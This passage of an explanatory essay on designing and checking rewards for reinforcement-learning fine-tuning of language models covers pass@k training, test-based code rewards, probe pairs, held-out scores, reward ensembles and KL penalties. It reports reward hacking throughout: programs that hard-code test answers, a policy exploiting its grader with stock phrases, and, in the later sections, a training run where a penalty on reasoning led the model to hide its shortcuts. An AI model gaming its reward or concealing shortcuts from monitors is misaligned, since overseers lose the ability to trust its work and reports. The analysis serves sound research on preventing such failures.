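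Other experiments have also found gains with many attempts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points with one attempt to 7 with 32, so it might disappear with a few hundred. A new algorithm reached a pass@32 of 73.9% from the same starting model, although Yue and colleagues had found little difference between six older algorithms.

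An overall score can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made it possible to solve some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Yue and colleagues' broad pattern can therefore be right even though training teaches a model to solve some new problems.

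The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32, but that it slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions. The paper suggests that the worked solutions had left less to discover.

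*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that once a model's strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one prompt. The theorem assumes that training only changes how often the model uses a fixed set of strategies, as in the table above, so it can't settle the main dispute, which is whether training adds new ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly sharpens skills a model already has, but may produce new ones on problems it can't quite solve.

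Ordinary training has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend what the model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends letting the model settle on one approach for easy problems while preserving variety on those it only sometimes solves.

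### Training for pass@k directly

Developers can also reward a whole set of k attempts, giving it 1 if any attempt is right (pass@k). *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this keeps outputs varied and leads to more solved problems, because training maximises the best reward in the set instead of the average. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) adds that people often ask a model several times and keep the answer they want. That is a good reason to train for pass@k only if they can recognise a right answer, as a programmer with reliable tests can but a patient asking about a dose probably can't.

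Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. If a problem's chance of success p rises slightly, its pass@k rises by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. With k = 8, this weight is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and only 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems.

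For any single problem, a change that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k. The two metrics can conflict across a set of problems because the problems share one set of model weights, so an update can improve some results at the expense of others. Suppose an update raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10% but lowers the chance of solving an easy one from 90% to 80%. Average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.45, while average pass@8 rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

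Barakat and colleagues cite earlier code-generation experiments in which pass@1 fell. They argue that pass@1 still matters in many applications, because extra attempts take time and money and some prompts have no reliable checker. The trade-off resembles the one in Chen and Karger's search experiments, where aiming for at least one relevant document reduced the total number of relevant ones.

### Tests as a reward for code

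For programming tasks, the grader usually runs a set of tests and returns 1 if the program passes them all. Yue and colleagues consider this a reliable check because a random guess would almost never pass every test. They also read some of the reasoning for mathematics and visual problems, but relied on the tests for code.

Luck isn't the only way a program can pass its tests without doing the task. Suppose the task is to sort any list of numbers, and the tests use three specific lists. A program that checks for those lists and returns stored answers earns the same reward as one that sorts. A model can write such a program most easily if it can read the tests or run them repeatedly. Tests can also reject a correct program, for example if they require exact wording for an error message when the task never specified that wording.

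Weak tests are a particular problem for pass@k. If 1% of a model's attempts at a task are faulty programs that pass anyway, the chance of at least one false success is 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and 92% with 256. Training on pass@k would then reward the model for producing a variety of faulty programs.

Even perfect tests would not solve the guessing problem. Kalai and colleagues classify SWE-bench, in which models try to fix faults in real software, as a right-or-wrong benchmark. A model that reports it could not find the fault scores 0, the same as one that presents a broken repair as finished.

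## How to choose and check a reward

A practitioner can catch some faulty rewards before training by scoring a few outputs whose order from best to worst is already clear. Judging that order requires knowing who will use the output and how much each kind of mistake harms them, because a list that helps one user may be useless to another.

### One gene task, two users

Suppose two teams want to train a model on OpenAI's gene task. The first works for a doctor who reads about the listed genes in order and stops after finding the right one or reaching the fifth. Each gene takes ten minutes, and the doctor would spend up to 500 minutes to find the right one, so the time spent on each gene offsets 2% of the value of success. The second team works for a laboratory that can test only the first gene on the list. The laboratory prefers to save the test for another patient if that gene has less than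 a 25% chance of being right.

Once the teams have written down these costs, the rewards almost follow from them:

- **Doctor:** 1 minus 0.02 × the position of the correct gene, if it is in the first five. Otherwise, minus 0.02 for each gene listed, up to five.
- **Laboratory:** 1 if the first gene is correct, 0 if the list is empty, and −1/3 if the first gene is wrong. (This is the t/(1 − t) penalty for wrong answers, with a threshold of 25%.)

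The table compares them with three standard metrics. The last row gives averages.

| Output | Hit@1 | Reciprocal rank | Recall@5 | Doctor | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gene 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Correct gene 2nd | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| Correct gene 5th | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Correct gene 6th | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Five wrong genes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
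| Two wrong genes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Empty list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble: 1st in 60% of cases, otherwise five wrong genes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

OpenAI advises developers to take answers that experts have already ranked and check that the grader's scores put them in the same order. The doctor's team could use four such pairs, with the better output first:

1. The correct gene fifth, against five wrong genes.
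2. The correct gene fifth, against the correct gene sixth, which the doctor would never reach.
3. Two wrong genes, against a list padded to five wrong genes.
4. The correct gene second every time, against the gamble.

Hit@1 fails on all four comparisons, with three ties and one reversal. Reciprocal rank gets the first two right, but it ties on the padded list and scores the gamble higher. Recall@5 fails only on the padded list, but it gives first and fifth place the same score, even though fifth place takes the doctor 40 minutes longer.

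The laboratory tests only the first gene, so it needs other pairs. First place should beat second, an empty list should beat a wrong gene, and the gamble should beat a guaranteed second place, which is worthless to the laboratory. Hit@1 and reciprocal rank both get the first and third pairs right and tie on the second. But reciprocal rank scores the gamble higher only because the odds are better than even. If the gamble succeeded 40% of the time, the laboratory would still want it, but reciprocal rank would score second place higher, so the gamble is worth testing at several odds.

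The doctor and the laboratory want opposite answers on the gamble, so no single reward can suit both. Comparing pairs of single lists could not have shown this, because it tests only the order of the scores.

Each of the five scores is also the same for two lists that differ only in how sound their explanations are, so the doctor's team needs either a second grader for the explanations or a separate check on them.

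These tests have limits. If the person who wrote the reward also writes the pairs, agreement mostly shows that the code does what its author intended, so a user should write some of the pairs. The pairs also cover only outputs that somebody thought of. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because training shifts the policy towards other outputs.

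Before training, a team can look for some of the bad outputs that earn a high reward by sampling 1,000 outputs from the starting model, sorting them by reward and reading the top 20. In Gans's example, the worst output had the highest reward but made up 2% of outputs. A random sample of 20 would probably miss it, but the top 20 of 1,000 would consist almost entirely of it.

### Designing a reward by trial and error

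Experienced people also get rewards wrong on simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

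Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Most had a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but many of these rewards failed when the corners were opposite.

One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 per step without eating. Walking to the food was too risky. If the food was nine steps away, the agent had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrived, and would then lose a point at every step until it got back to the water.

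The participant had judged each state separately and ignored how the points would add up. Most of the others (83%) also ranked states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. In language-model fine-tuning, an output usually gets a single reward, so there may be nothing to accumulate. But a developer who checks only that good lists score above bad ones makes a similar mistake, because the average also depends on how far apart the scores are.

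Participants tried about four rewards each. All but one participant added rewards for intermediate actions such as drinking, although every available algorithm could have learned from a reward that only gave a point for each time step without hunger.

This trial and error also fitted rewards to one setup. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger and the submitted one to 1,031. A clear win required a gap of only 20,000 steps out of a possible million, so a few of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

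The same problem appeared in a larger computer experiment. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them, then changed the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only about 0.07. In a test with 107 rewards, changing the algorithm also reshuffled the rankings.

The study covered one toy game, and its agents started with far less knowledge than a language model does. Its results are still a reason for a team to compare its candidate rewards again after changing the algorithm or its settings, especially since GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can change what a reward favours.

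### Scores kept out of training

Once training starts, the team needs scores that the model isn't trained to raise. The probe pairs help choose them, because if both answers in a pair get the same reward, the reward doesn't measure the difference between them. The doctor's team might track hit@1 and regularly ask an expert to rate the explanations for a small sample of cases.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without using the known answers. The reward was based on the probability that the policy itself would reply "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a run that used the known answers. When they trained for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed.

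The outputs showed that the policy had learned to exploit the grader by repeating its final answer and writing phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping training when validation accuracy starts to fall can avoid the collapse, but that the grader remains just as easy to exploit.

This check needs known answers, which the method was meant to avoid, but a few may be enough. When the researchers showed the grader the correct answer for 1% of the prompts, accuracy fell only slightly in the long run, and with 10% it stayed stable. Answers shown to the grader become part of the reward, so a team should reserve others for the held-out check. School mathematics is also an easy case because each problem has one short answer.

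*EvalStop* (2026) also supports early stopping, though its evidence is weaker because all the runs were simulated. Its method is designed for services that train many models at once, and stops a run when the run's scores on separate evaluations show overoptimisation. The paper reports that 98% of the runs it stopped were cases of reward hacking, and that it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping every run at a fixed point, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught half as many bad ones.

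*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping on Llama 2 7B, ending training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. The resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty, but the judge was GPT-4, which may have weaknesses.

A held-out score is useful only if it doesn't share the reward's flaws. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, the policy's self-praising refusals also got high scores from the separate judge, so stopping training when that judge's score began to fall would not have helped. The team also has to read outputs, preferably starting with the highest-scoring ones, because those the reward overvalues tend to be among them.

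Small evaluation sets can mislead too. With 200 cases and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a single small drop is a poor reason to stop training. Picking the saved copy of the model with the highest score tends to overstate its performance. If ten copies were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. A team should therefore measure its final result on cases it did not use to choose the copy.

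### Groups of reward models

Averaging several reward models might cancel out the exploitable flaws in each. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The closer a reward is to the true reward on the starting model's outputs, the more of the improvement in that reward carries over to the true one, and averaging can bring it closer.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

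variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of four judges cuts the variance to 25% of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 62.5% if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can bring the variance below 50%. Four judges reduce it as much as 1.6 independent judges would, and a hundred reduce it about as much as two.

Agreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge adds a point for a long answer. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were a point better, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. They also show that random error in a single outside measure looks the same as an error shared by all the judges. They suggest using two measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate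 judge, because their errors are less likely to coincide.

In earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab summarise, groups of reward models often reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the models already differed before reward training. But when Rentschler and Roberts tried a group of four evaluators from different developers, accuracy still collapsed because the policy found stock phrases that most of the four accepted. Showing one evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding three more evaluators.

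### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty has done little to protect against a flawed grader. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. When the stronger judge scored these policies, each showed about as much reward hacking as one trained with no penalty.

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the starting model's relative odds between any two outputs with the same reward. If a grader rewards correct answers and tricks equally, the penalty pulls their proportions back towards those of the starting model, whether or not that mix is good.

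*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small controlled experiment in which a strong KL penalty did harm. Without the penalty, training made tricks rarer among the accepted answers. The penalty removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other conditions, training made tricks much more common, and staying near the starting mix would have been an improvement. A team can't tell which case it is in without checking some accepted answers by hand.

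### Combining several scores

The doctor's team could add a grader for explanations to its reward. The weights then set an exchange rate between the two aims, which may differ from what they seem to imply. Suppose the explanation gets a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is

doctor's list reward + 0.5 × explanation score

Once the model reliably ranks the correct gene in the first five, most of the reward it can still gain comes from the explanation, even though the list appears to count for twice as much. Moving the gene from fifth place to first adds only 0.08, the same as raising the explanation score by 0.16. This emphasis on the explanation may be right for this doctor, but the team should choose it deliberately.

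The model can also earn the explanation points without finding the gene. Five wrong genes score −0.10 + 0.50 = 0.40 with a highly rated explanation, and −0.10 with a worthless one. Training would reward persuasive explanations for wrong genes, which could mislead the doctor more than a list with no explanation. Giving explanation points only when the correct gene is in the first five removes this incentive.

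OpenAI's documentation has a simpler example, in which a model extracts a name and an email address and the reward is the average of the two scores. A perfect name with a wrong address therefore earns 0.5. If a wrong address makes the record useless, multiplying the scores would be better, because that answer would then earn nothing. But a model that always gets the address wrong would get no credit for improving the name.

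Rentschler and Roberts use a method between these two. They ask the evaluator several questions, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is brief, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of a favourable reply. An output with probabilities of 1 and 0.25 has a higher average than one with 0.6 and 0.6. But the second output has the higher sum of logarithms (−1.02 compared with −1.39), because a very low score on one question is hard to make up on another.

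Adding a term helps most when outputs that exploit one term lose points on the other. For example, CIDEr penalized the repetitive captions that SPICE rewarded. A new term can also reward something the other terms miss, as ReasonRank's recall term did by giving credit for passages that a later window could still move up. Each new term needs its own probe pairs, including one in which an output does very well on that term and badly on everything else.

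### Penalties that hide a fault

A penalty added to correct a fault can fail if it depends on a visible sign of the fault, because the model can remove the sign without fixing the fault.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

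If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A team that counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty had no visible reasoning to act on, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

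A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to exploit their graders. Models trained with a KL penalty still exploited the graders, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty probably kept the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written, while the reward changed the solution.

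In the gene task, too, a team that disliked uncertain explanations could take points off for phrases such as "I'm not sure", but the model might then guess just as often while sounding confident. The laboratory's reward instead penalises choosing the wrong gene, so the model doesn't earn a higher reward by leaving out such phrases.
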